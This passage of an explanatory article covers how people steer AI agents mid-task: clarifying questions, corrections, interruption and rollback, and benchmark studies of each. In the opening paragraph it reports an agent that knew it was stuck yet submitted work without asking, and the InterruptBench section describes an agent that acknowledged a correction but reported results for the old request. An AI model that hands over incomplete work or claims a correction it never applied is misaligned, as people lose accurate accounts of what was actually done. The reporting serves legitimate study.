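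When the GPT models failed, they usually hadn't noticed that anything was missing and carried on with a wrong belief. *LHAW* (2026), another set of tasks with missing information, uses the label "false confidence" for agents that rely on an assumption they should have checked. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing, but in 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the task required, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted the work without asking.

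Training can improve how well agents ask questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap in the task, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model then asked better questions and completed more of the tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database queries also helped with programming, and vice versa. Agents are usually trained to complete tasks, which gives them little practice at noticing that a task is missing information, so the poor results may reflect that training more than a lasting limit.

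### When the answer arrives

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses value. They removed one piece of information from each task, then supplied it in a message after the agent had completed a set share of the expected work. The agents couldn't ask, so the timing didn't depend on whether they noticed the gap. The table gives results from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks that use outside tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of harder programming issues. "Goal" means that the brief was unclear about what to produce, and "input" that it didn't specify which data to use. Each number is the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded.

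| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal helped almost as much as a complete brief, but the same answer halfway through helped very little. The tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so an agent that starts with the wrong approach soon uses up most of its effort. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. Their programming results don't support this, since even an answer 90% of the way through raised the success rate. Each row of results also rests on fewer than 30 combinations of task and model,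 so small differences mean little. In a third benchmark, which simulates office work, the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference, perhaps because agents rarely succeeded even with a complete brief.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 office sessions in which agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask sooner.

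Asking sooner is also hard, because an agent that hasn't looked at the records doesn't know what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task and let it ask questions, but gave it no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The analyst had the same problem with the regional offices.

The agent can avoid much of this by reading before it builds. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and learned almost as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek's model asked straight away, and many of its questions were about technical details the user couldn't be expected to know. For the customer table, the agent could spend a few minutes reading every table, send its questions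 in one message, and change nothing until the analyst replies.

### Turning a vague request into small choices

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the agent settle nearly everything before the work begins. The system is for people who want a website but don't know how to specify one. It splits the request into a tree, with broad topics such as core functions at the top and small decisions at the ends of the branches. For each small decision, the user picks from a few options, ranks them, or answers that they don't care or don't know. The system records the preference and revises the rest of the tree accordingly. At the end, it writes a requirements document for a coding agent.

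The closed questions make it easier for someone to express a preference they couldn't have put into words. In one example, the system asks how to check the reviews that visitors post, and offers three technical options. When the user doesn't know, the system asks whether they would rather have a relaxed, open site or stricter measures to keep it safe, which a person can answer without knowing how websites work.

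Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 real websites. They derived a list of requirements from each site, and a simulated user treated that list as its goal. With GPT-5, the final document met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 57% to 62%. The headline result is a 54% relative improvement with Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 36% to 55%. That may overstate the gain, because the average of the scores for the document's five parts rose by only about 31%.

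They then had a coding agent build websites from the documents and compared them with sites built without any questions. A language model judged that the share of requirements met rose from 34% to 66%. Human judges, who scored only the sites that could be put online, saw a rise from 45% to 52%. The human scores are the better guide to what a user would notice, and they suggest that much of the improvement in the documents didn't carry over to the websites, or that the model scored too generously.

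Zhou and colleagues tested the system with only one real person, on 10 cases, and gave that person the requirements in advance. The documents improved as the person answered more questions. This result shows that small choices can draw out a goal that someone already has, but not that they help someone form one. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system could build on an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes the later questions. If the analyst says at the start that a customer is "an account", every later question may be about accounts, and the analyst may never get to say that three accounts can belong to one firm.

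### Errors the agent doesn't suspect

An agent can't ask about a mistake it doesn't know it might be making. Suppose it finds the log-in column first, never opens the payments table and is 97% sure that "active" means having logged in. A wrong reading would take 30 minutes to redo, so the agent puts the expected loss at less than a minute and doesn't ask, because asking would take 2 minutes of the analyst's time. If readings it holds with that much confidence are right only 60% of the time, the true expected loss is 12 minutes, and the agent has applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate. An analyst who happens to see the query can catch this mistake, because they know what "active" means however confident the agent is.

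*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) provides evidence that agents overlook such things, in tasks where the user doesn't know the answer either. In its main example, payments on a website keep timing out, and the user asks for a feature that retries them. The logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, so retrying it charges the customer twice. The user hasn't thought of this, and if the agent asked "What should happen after a time-out?", would probably answer "try again".

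They built 64 tasks like this, with five requirements each. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them, but an agent could discover the rest from the code, the records or its own experiments. The agent could also question a simulated user, who knew only part of what was needed. Eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with a complete specification. Agents had up to four attempts, and the user described what had gone wrong after each failure, but this didn't close the gap. Having the agent plan before it started didn't close it either.

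Success required meeting all five requirements, and Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to mislead, so losses in everyday use should be smaller. Agents often failed because they fixed the one case the user had reported and missed the rule behind it. Some never opened the record that would have settled the matter, and others had the evidence but didn't use it. Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence, not as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 percentage points compared with telling them to follow it literally.

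The same work suggests that many questions are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, so a better agent would not have needed to ask about them or be corrected. The rest had to come from the user, and an agent can ask for them only if it realises they exist.

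The analyst may also be unable to answer. If the agent asks them at the start to define a customer, they might say "one per contract" just to get the work moving, and the agent would then treat a guess as a decision. People who favour asking have a good reply, which is that the agent can first work out how each answer would change the total. It could write, "Three offices of Northgate have separate contracts. If I count firms, the total is 3,600. If I count contracts, it is 3,750. Which do you want to report?" The analyst then has a concrete case to consider.

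This makes asking much more like steering, since the person is again reacting to partial work. The agent has chosen which part to show, so the person doesn't have to search for it. In the payment example, an agent that had read the logs could tell the user that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and ask whether to check before charging again. Even a user who had never thought about double charges would know the answer at once.

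## How well agents take a correction in mid-task

When the agent asks how to count Northgate's three contracts, the analyst's answer arrives partway through the task. Any correction the analyst volunteers also arrives mid-task. Either message helps only if the agent acts on it, revises the work that depended on the old interpretation and leaves the rest alone. Supporters of early delegation doubt that agents do this reliably. If an agent handles one complete brief better than the same information in pieces, the analyst might do better to give a new agent a full brief with the new definition than to correct the agent already at work.

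### How a message reaches a running agent

A model receives a message only when the harness sends it a prompt. If the analyst writes while a command is running, the harness must either hold the message or stop the command. Suppose the analyst types "'Active' means paying" while the agent is running a slow query on log-in dates, after which it will draw a chart and archive the "inactive" customers.

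If the harness queues this message until the turn ends, the agent finishes the query, draws the chart and archives the customers before it reads the correction. Queueing is better for requests that can wait, such as "add a chart by region when you've finished".

The harness can also insert the message before the next model step, as it does in Sen's agent. The query finishes, and the model sees the result and the correction together when it chooses its next action. The analyst has wasted a query but prevented the archiving. Apodex uses the same method and also lets the user attach new files to the message. According to Sen, Codex offers both queueing and steering.

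The third option is to stop the agent at once. *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Alibaba's framework for building agents. A signal from the user cancels the agent loop. The framework keeps whatever the model had written or the tool had returned by then, and records that the user interrupted. The developer decides what happens next, such as a quick reply or a new call to the model. Because the interruption is on record, the model can resume, revise its approach or drop it.

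| Method | What happens to the running query | What else the agent does before it reads the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | It finishes | Draws the chart and archives the customers |
| Insert | It finishes | Nothing |
| Stop | The harness cancels it and keeps any partial output | Nothing |

Insertion works badly when one command does a lot. A script that deletes rows from ten tables is a single step, so a message sent during the first deletion may not reach the agent until all ten are done. Stopping the script limits the damage but doesn't reverse it. If the agent is emailing 500 customers and the analyst stops it after 200, those 200 emails have already been sent. The model may learn from a note that the action was interrupted but not how far it got, and if the agent reruns the whole command, it will email some customers twice.

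### What the agent should keep

After reading a correction, the agent has to work out which finished work is now wrong. In Apodex's system, a lead agent writes its plan on a task board that lists each piece of work, its result and what it depends on. When the user rejects an assumption, the agent should redo only the pieces that relied on it. For the customer table, these are the count, the chart and the archive. The repaired addresses and merged duplicates don't depend on the meaning of "active", so the agent should keep them.

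Apodex trained its model on many kinds of intervention because they call for different responses. If the user corrects a fact, the lead agent should revise part of the board and tell any other agents whose work is affected. If the user asks for an update, it should answer briefly while the work continues. This is the developer's account of its own design. The agent can still miss a dependency that it never wrote on the board.

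A correction changes what the agent does next, but the analyst may also need a rollback, which returns the work to an earlier saved state. Sen's agent carries out each task on its own branch, a separate line of changes in the version-control system Git. If the user has unsaved changes in the project, the agent first copies them to the branch so it starts from what the user sees. It later merges only its own changes. The user can accept the whole branch or throw it away.

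Throwing away the branch would undo the one bad deletion but also lose two hours of good merging. The analyst can avoid this by asking the agent to save a version after each correction they accept. Like the copies Claude Code makes, Git restores only files, so it doesn't bring back a deleted database row or an email.

Restoring the files leaves the failed attempt in the conversation. Starting a new session removes it but may also lose the corrections. Within the same chat, Sen's agent carries at most ten earlier tasks into a new one. When there are more, it keeps the first two and the most recent ones and drops those in between. If the analyst settled the meaning of "active" in the fourth of fifteen requests, the agent may not have that definition when it starts the sixteenth.

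### One change during a web task

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tested how well agents adjust to a message inserted during a task. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and a shop's management pages. A model rewrote each request in three ways, each with a follow-up message. In an addition, the rewritten request leaves out a detail that the message supplies. In a revision, it contains an error that the message corrects. In a retraction, it has an extra condition that the message withdraws. The rewritten request and its message together mean the same as the original request, so the original answer remains correct.

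For each task, they first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth. They measured success by how many further actions the agent needed:

SR(*k*) = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*τ*ᵢ ≤ *k*]

Here *N* is the number of tasks, and *τ*ᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the message to succeed at task *i*. The bracket is 1 if *τ*ᵢ is at most *k* and 0 otherwise. SR(10) is therefore the share of tasks the agent succeeds at within ten actions of the message.

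With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. The other models' success also levelled off after about ten actions. The tasks were short, usually limited to 30 model calls, so ten isn't a general rule. Still, the results suggest that a person should check whether a correction has worked soon after sending it, because an agent that hasn't acted on it by then may never do so.

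The table shows the final results for additions. The last two columns compare how many tokens (word fragments) each model wrote with and without the message.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Extra tokens when both runs failed | Extra tokens when both runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | 351 | 159 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% | 1,128 | −897 |
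| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% | 2,624 | −188 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% | 30% | 304 | −78 |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% | 51 | −218 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% | 36 | 6 |

All the models did much better with the message, but even the best one failed nearly half the tasks. The gain was also large for revisions, where agents without the message hardly ever succeeded and Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions. It was smaller for retractions, because agents more often reached the right answer without being told that a condition no longer applied.

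Agents sometimes did much more work when they failed to recover after a correction. On tasks that Haiku failed with or without the message, the message led it to write 2,624 more tokens on average, about two-thirds of what it wrote in a typical run without the message. Sonnet used about 22 more actions on the four tasks that it completed without the message but failed with it. When both runs succeeded, the message made little difference to the number of actions. An agent that writes more and more after a correction without getting closer to the goal has probably not taken in the correction.

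An agent can accept a correction and still get the answer wrong. In one example, a user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point, the user said the journey should begin at Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. The analyst's agent could make the same mistake by writing "active means paying" in its summary while still counting log-ins in the total.

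Zou and colleagues also gave agents three messages in a row, mixing the three types. Opus succeeded in 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after three. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the early messages left the request incomplete. But DeepSeek gained nothing from the third message. Even with the full request, Opus did worse than when it received only a single addition, perhaps because the opening requests contained more mistakes.

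All six models date from 2025, so current agents would probably score higher. In the runs without a message, the agent never received the missing information. The comparison therefore shows that a correction is much better than none, but it doesn't measure how much the agent lost by not having the information from the start.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several messages. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the same pieces came in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the rewording explained little of the fall. Models tended to attempt a full answer too early and then build on its mistakes. The models tested were mostly chat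 models from 2024 and early 2025, working without a harness or tools.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *SWE-INTERACT*, using coding agents released in 2026. They ran 75 programming tasks with layered requirements in two versions and graded both with the same tests. In one version, the agent received the complete description at the start. In the other, a simulated user opened with a brief or incomplete request, looked at the agent's plan and code, and supplied further requirements as feedback. They modelled this user on the "expert nitpickers" that Baumann and colleagues found in real sessions. The user spoke only when the agent sent a message, so corrections came only between stretches of work.

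Claude Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks with the complete description and 27% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21% to 19%, a difference too small to mean much on 75 tasks. With the simulated user, Opus also needed 181 steps per task instead of 56, and its cost rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT-5.5 needed 425 steps instead of 109, and its cost rose from $2.78 to $9.84.

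The best agents found out most of what the user wanted. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model break each task into smaller goals and score the work against them after each round of feedback. GPT-5.5 and both Claude models eventually addressed more than 90% of these goals on average. But addressing a goal is easier than passing the tests, because code can include every requested feature and still fail if one of them handles an unusual case wrongly.

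GPT-5.5 labeled the causes of failure in 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, where the agent had understood the requirement but written faulty code. Another third were for requirements that the user had mentioned earlier but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the agent wasn't to blame.

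The remainder, less than a tenth, were regressions, in which the agent broke something that had worked while carrying out a new request. On these tasks, agents were more likely to lose track of a request than to damage earlier work while carrying one out. The bugs are harder to interpret because the best models failed about half the tasks even when given a complete description, so many of their bugs may have had nothing to do with the conversation.

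### How much of the fall comes from gradual disclosure

Another experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues casts doubt on whether revealing requirements gradually halves an agent's success, as the headline comparison suggests. They replaced the nitpicker with a neutral simulated user, instructed simply to give the requirements when the agent asked. In the example they publish, this user gave a full specification in its first message and made one small comment on the plan. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. In the last column, Claude Opus 4.7 plays the nitpicker.

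| Model | Complete description | Neutral user | Nitpicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

These figures mean that Opus 4.8 solved 38 tasks with the complete description, 22 with the neutral user and 17 with the nitpicker. Most of the drop therefore came between the complete description and the neutral user. The neutral conversations averaged three or four exchanges, so the information may still have arrived in more than one piece. The simulated user may also have paraphrased the description and lost details that the tests checked. The nitpicker's slower disclosure lowered the two best models' scores by only another four to seven percentage points.

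Which model played the user mattered about as much. With GPT-5.5 as the nitpicker, Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks. This user inspected the agent's files far more often and gave feedback in more, smaller pieces. If gradual disclosure were the main problem, Opus should have done worse with this user. Closer inspection may have made up for the slower disclosure, although GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse as agents with the same user.

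Kimi, by contrast, submitted its work after the first correction in most runs, before the user could say what else was missing. An agent that treats each correction as the last will be hard to steer, even if it carries out each request well.

### When no complete brief exists

In both Laban and colleagues' experiments and SWE-INTERACT, the researchers started with a complete specification, hid parts of it from the agent, and measured how much worse the agent performed. This is good evidence against withholding requirements the user already knows.

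However, the analyst didn't know about the regional offices, so they couldn't have written the kind of complete brief that did so well in these experiments. They could either leave the gap in the brief or fill it during the work. In InterruptBench, which is closer to that choice, the correction raised Opus 4.5's success rate from 13% to 55%.

A rough calculation combines the two kinds of evidence. Let *c* be the chance of success with a complete brief, *u* the chance with an incomplete one and *s* the chance with steering. If the analyst's brief has a probability *q* of being complete, delegating early succeeds with probability:

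*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *u*

SWE-INTERACT gives a *c* of about 0.51 and an *s* of about 0.27 for Opus 4.8. Suppose *u* is 0.05, since an agent that never learns of a requirement will rarely pass a test for it. Delegating early is then better only if *q* is above about 48%. An analyst who is 90% sure that the brief covers everything should delegate, and one who has never looked at the records should probably steer.

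The calculation does not account for retries. An analyst who delegates can read the result, improve the brief and try again, which raises the chance of eventual success and strengthens the case for delegation. The calculation also assumes an analyst who knows the whole specification, as the simulated user did, whereas a real analyst may steer for an hour and never notice the regional offices. This also favours delegation, unless the analyst would have missed the offices in a finished table too.

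A fairer experiment would start with people who haven't settled their goal. Some would steer the agent as it worked, while others would write the best brief they could and revise it after seeing a finished result. The researchers would then ask both groups which result they would accept. SWE-INTERACT is no substitute for this experiment, because its user never discovers anything.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

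The results also depend on whether the simulated user behaves like a person. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested several simulators against 89 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Its own simulator extracts what the real user wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. Each time a new agent finishes a piece of work, the simulator checks which requests now apply and writes a reply. For example, if the real user objected to an early commit, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also commits too early.

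Kim and colleagues gave each simulator a recorded conversation up to a certain point and had a model rate how closely its next reply resembled the real one. Their own simulator scored 53 out of 100, and one built like SWE-INTERACT's scored 35. The SWE-INTERACT version wasn't an exact copy, because they ran it on another model and gave it lists of requirements drawn from the recordings. They were also comparing a competitor with their own system. Even so, a top score of 53 leaves a lot of room for doubt about how realistic any of the simulators are.

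Another test bears more directly on steering. Kim and colleagues replayed each session with two agents, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. A realistic user should have an easier time with the second agent. They scored each replay by multiplying the share of goals the agent met by:

(*n*₍real₎ + 1) / (*n*₍sim₎ + 1)

Here *n*₍real₎ is the number of messages the real user sent after the opening request, and *n*₍sim₎ is the number the simulated user sent. An agent that needs twice as many messages as the original session therefore loses roughly half its score. With Kim and colleagues' simulator, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66% of the comparisons. With the SWE-INTERACT design, it won 51%, which is about chance.

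A simulated user that works through a list may give an agent little credit for getting something right unprompted, and it can also create extra work. In 70% of replays, the simulator built like SWE-INTERACT's asked at least once for something the real user never requested, such as another round of checks. If SWE-INTERACT's own simulator does the same, real developers would probably need fewer steps than SWE-INTERACT reports. Kim and colleagues' simulator had the same fault in 52% of replays, so it is also an imperfect measure of how much work steering takes.

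They then used it to compare five recent models on 58 recorded tasks. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when the opening request was detailed and third when it was brief, while Claude Opus 5.5 did the reverse. On tasks where some requests arose only from events during the work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Sol fourth. Each model attempted each task only once, and the groups had 23 to 35 tasks, so the exact order may change. Still, the agent that best follows a complete specification may not be the best one to steer.

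Sixteen people also replayed their own sessions with three agents. They said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% didn't. Three people complained that the simulator kept insisting on something they would have let go.

This simulator can't discover a goal either. Kim and colleagues designed it to ask only for things that the real user asked for. It sometimes requests extra work anyway, but it isn't built to refine its goal when a new agent's output might have led the real user to do so. It also treats whatever users didn't object to as accepted, though some users may have missed a fault.

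### Continuing or starting again

Neither InterruptBench nor SWE-INTERACT tests whether a person should continue a steered session or start a new one, but both have relevant results. On InterruptBench tasks that Opus 4.5 completed both with and without a mid-task addition, it used about two fewer actions with the addition. An agent that started over after 60% of the work would normally have needed more actions, so Opus was probably building on what it had already done. This favours continuing the session after one clear change.

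Starting again makes more sense as the changes add up. By the end of a long session, the person has a complete list of requirements, like the one SWE-INTERACT gives agents at the start in its easier version. Laban and colleagues advise users to put these requirements into one message and open a new conversation. For Opus 4.8, a fresh run with the complete description cost less than half as much as a steered one. After steering has failed, a fresh run should succeed less than 51% of the time, because the tasks that a steered agent fails are probably harder than average and most people's notes are less careful than a benchmark's written descriptions.

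The person can also choose separately whether to keep the work and whether to keep the conversation. If the merged customer table is right but the conversation contains three definitions of "active", the analyst can open a new session on the same table with the final definition in its brief. When Sen's agent continues in a new session, it receives useful instructions not to redo completed work and to rethink its approach if it has been repeating itself without progress.

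The opposite choice makes sense when the agent has understood the task but has run one destructive command. The analyst can restore the saved table and stay in the same conversation, which already contains the details about free trials, regional offices and Northgate. After the rollback, the analyst should tell the agent which version of the table it now has, because the conversation still describes the one with the missing rows.

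## When steering is faster than delegating early

After a morning of corrections and a rollback, the analyst may wonder whether writing a longer brief and leaving the agent alone would have been quicker. That depends on whether they count their own attention, elapsed time or agent cost. Attention is the time they spend writing the brief, looking at the work and sorting out problems. Elapsed time is how long they wait for an acceptable result, including hours asleep or in meetings. Agent cost is what the company pays to run the model.

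Reducing one of these can increase another. If the analyst starts at six in the evening and needs the number at nine the next morning, delegating lets the agent work overnight, even if it leads to more rework. If they need the number by lunchtime, finding out at 11:30 that the agent counted log-ins would leave too little time to fix it.

### The break-even point

The comparison below counts only the minutes of attention the analyst spends, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured. If the analyst delegates, there is a 60% chance that the result misses the goal and takes 45 minutes to fix, compared with 20% if they steer.

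| | Delegating early | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the brief | 10 | 3 |
| Check-ins | 0 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Final review | 20 | 10 |
| Expected rework | 0.6 × 45 = 27 | 0.2 × 45 = 9 |
| Total | 57 | 42 |

Steering saves 15 minutes on average, but only because it makes rework less likely. When neither approach needs rework, steering takes 33 minutes and delegating takes 30. When both need it, steering takes 78 minutes and delegating takes 75.

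Delegating is faster if its chance of rework is below about 27%, because 30 + 0.27 × 45 is about 42 minutes, the expected time with steering. This assumes the chance of rework with steering stays at 20%, but a better agent would probably need less rework either way. Steering takes 3 minutes longer before any rework, so it is faster overall only if it lowers the chance of rework by more than 3/45, or about 7 percentage points. If an agent needs rework 10% of the time when left alone and 5% when steered, delegating is slightly faster.

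How long rework takes matters as much as how likely it is. With the original probabilities of 60% and 20%, steering is worthwhile only if rework takes more than 7.5 minutes. Five check-ins aren't worthwhile to avoid fixing the colours in a chart, but they might be to avoid correcting a customer definition used in six reports.

The result also depends on steering needing a shorter brief and a shorter final review. The shorter review is plausible, because someone who has seen five partial results knows where to look. But if the analyst reviews the finished table as thoroughly as they would without the check-ins, steering takes 52 minutes. If they also spend 10 minutes on the brief, it takes 59 minutes and is slower than delegating, unless the better brief prevents some of the rework. The five check-ins would also use up the whole 15-minute saving if the analyst needed three minutes after each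 one to get back into their other work.

Agent cost rarely changes whether steering is worthwhile for a single task of this size. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $6.71 more per task with a simulated user than with a complete description. If steering the customer table added the same amount, the analyst would pay $6.71 to save 15 minutes, which is worthwhile if their time is worth more than about $27 an hour.

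Elapsed time depends mostly on when the analyst finds the mistake. If the agent needs two hours for the table and chooses the wrong definition ten minutes in, an analyst who checks in at 20 minutes loses ten minutes of work. An analyst who delegates finds the mistake after two hours and may have to wait nearly as long again. But steering can add delay if the agent stops to wait for feedback while the analyst is in a meeting.

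### How often to check in

Five check-ins in a two-hour task may be too many or too few. Frequent check-ins use more attention, while rare ones let the agent work longer on a mistake. Let *c* be the minutes of attention that a check-in takes, *T* the minutes between check-ins, and *r* the number of wrong turns the agent takes per minute. A wrong turn is equally likely to come at any point between two check-ins, so on average the agent works on it for *T*/2 minutes before the analyst notices. Let *w* be the value of a minute of lost agent work compared with a minute of the analyst's attention. The total cost per minute is then:

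*c*/*T* + *r* × *w* × *T*/2

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c* / (*w* × *r*))

John Young derived the same formula in 1974 for computers that save their state at regular intervals, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. Here, a check-in corresponds to a save and a wrong turn to a crash.

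The weight *w* is close to 1 if the analyst has nothing else to do until the agent finishes, because the analyst also loses each minute the agent loses. If they have other work and only the cost of the model matters, *w* might be 0.1. The table gives the best interval, in minutes, when a check-in takes 4 minutes.

| Wrong turns | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | 11 | 35 |
| One an hour | 22 | 69 |
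| One every four hours | 44 | 139 |

Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many wrong turns needs check-ins half as often. The exact interval doesn't matter much. With one wrong turn an hour and *w* at 1, checking every 22 minutes takes up about 22 minutes per hour, half in check-ins and half in lost work. Checking twice or half as often raises the total to about 27 minutes.

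In practice, many coding turns end before any of these intervals has passed. Baumann and colleagues found that requests to write or change code led to turns averaging 6.3 minutes. It is natural to check such short turns when they end, so the formula is useful mainly for longer runs.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that wrong turns are equally likely throughout the task. In the customer-table task, most of them come early, when the agent chooses its sources and definitions. If the agent makes four wrong turns an hour at first and later only one every four hours, the analyst should check about every 11 minutes at the start and about every 44 minutes later.

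The 22-minute interval also assumes that the analyst always notices a wrong turn at the next check-in. If they notice only half the time, the agent works on the mistake for an average of 1.5*T* minutes instead of 0.5*T*, and the best interval falls to about 13 minutes. Checking more often helps only if each check gives them a new chance to notice the error. Otherwise, they should look at something different, such as the list of customers.

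A check-in takes longer after a longer gap because there is more to read. This doesn't affect how often to check, since the analyst reads the same total amount of work however they divide it up. Only the fixed part of *c* matters, such as the time spent remembering what the agent was doing. If that takes 2 of the 4 minutes, the best interval is about 15 minutes.

Checking at regular intervals fails most seriously when damage doesn't grow steadily with time. An agent can delete the original table in a second, and no sensible interval protects against that, so such actions still need approval. A wrong definition may do little harm until the agent starts writing reports that use it, so it makes more sense to check just before that step than to wait for a timer.

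Peter Steinberger, a developer who blogs as steipete, writes that before he gives an agent a change, he estimates how long it should take and how many files it should touch, which he calls its "blast radius". If the agent takes longer than he expected, he stops it and asks for its status, then redirects it, abandons the attempt or lets it continue. An overrun suggests that something has gone wrong, so he checks when a mistake is more likely. These checks won't catch an agent that quickly and confidently counts the wrong thing.

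### One-shot and incremental work

The most direct evidence comes from a small study with an old model. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues in projects they had contributed to before. The developers used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some gave the agent the whole issue and asked for a solution. Others split the issue into smaller tasks and gave the agent the next one only when they were satisfied with the last.

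The incremental approach succeeded on 83% of issues and the one-shot approach on 38%. Success meant that the developer was satisfied enough to submit the change, sometimes after final configuration or tests outside the session. The incremental approach took more prompts per issue, averaging 11.0 compared with 7.0 for the one-shot approach. But dividing these averages by the success rates suggests that it took fewer prompts per solved issue, roughly 13 compared with 18.

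The study's failure rates, 17% and 62%, are close to the 20% and 60% in the illustration. Current agents should do much better when given a whole issue, which would narrow the study's gap of 45 percentage points. But with the illustration's times, steering is faster as long as the gap is more than about 7 points.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The success rates cover only 29 issues. Developers dropped four others for unrelated reasons, such as doubting that the issue was real. Developers also chose their own approach, and those who worked incrementally might have done better with either one. They read existing code on 83% of their issues, compared with 60% for the others, and more often told the agent things that only someone familiar with the project would know. Most participants were new to this kind of agent, and each session lasted about an hour, so some unfinished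 one-shot work might have succeeded with more time.

The study also provides little evidence about attention. Kumar and colleagues didn't compare how long the approaches took, because they had asked participants to think aloud. Developers, including those who had handed over a whole issue, watched the agent live after 84% of prompts. Delegating therefore freed less attention for the one-shot group than it would for someone who goes to a meeting while the agent works. The one-shot group could also correct the first result, so the study compares dividing up a task with handing it over whole, more than steering with judging only a finished result.

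### Minutes per hundred lines

Baumann and colleagues' data from real sessions also seem to support staying involved. Sessions in which the developer and the agent both wrote code took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines. The median was 10.7 minutes when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 7.6 minutes when the developer wrote all of it and used the agent only for other help.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Baumann and colleagues had to divide the length of the session, excluding idle periods of more than two minutes, by all the lines the developer committed. This counts lines the developer wrote outside the session but not the time spent writing them. If the agent wrote half the code in a typical shared session, 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines would be 11 minutes per 100 lines of the agent's code, about the same as when the agent wrote nearly everything.

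Shared authorship isn't the same as steering, either. Users pushed back at similar rates in both groups, so many developers who let the agent write all the code were steering it too. The groups may also have worked on different kinds of projects. Baumann and colleagues could clearly match only 47.7% of sessions to committed code. Lines of code are also a crude measure of value, because a developer who steers an agent towards a simpler solution might end up with fewer lines and look slower.

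In the same sessions, about 59% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, and developers deleted most of the rest. The share was 65% when the agent wrote nearly all the code and 56% when the agent and developer both wrote it. Developers who shared the writing may have discarded more because they were using the agent to try things out, or because they had higher standards. Either way, people pay for a lot of agent-written code that never reaches the finished work.

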